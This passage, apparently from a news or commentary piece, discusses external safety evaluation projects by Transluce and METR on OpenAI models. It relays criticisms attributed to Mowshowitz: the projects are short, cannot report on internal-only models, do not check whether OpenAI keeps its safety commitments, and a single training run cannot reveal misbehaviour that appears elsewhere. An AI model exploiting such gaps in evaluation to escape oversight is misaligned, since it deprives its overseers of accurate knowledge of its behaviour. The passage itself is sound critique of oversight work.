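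Transluce's project comes closest to checking for missing scenarios, since a gap in the tests may reflect a gap in the threat model. But it lasts only six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but studying a single training run can't reveal a failure that appears only in another run or after employees start using the model.
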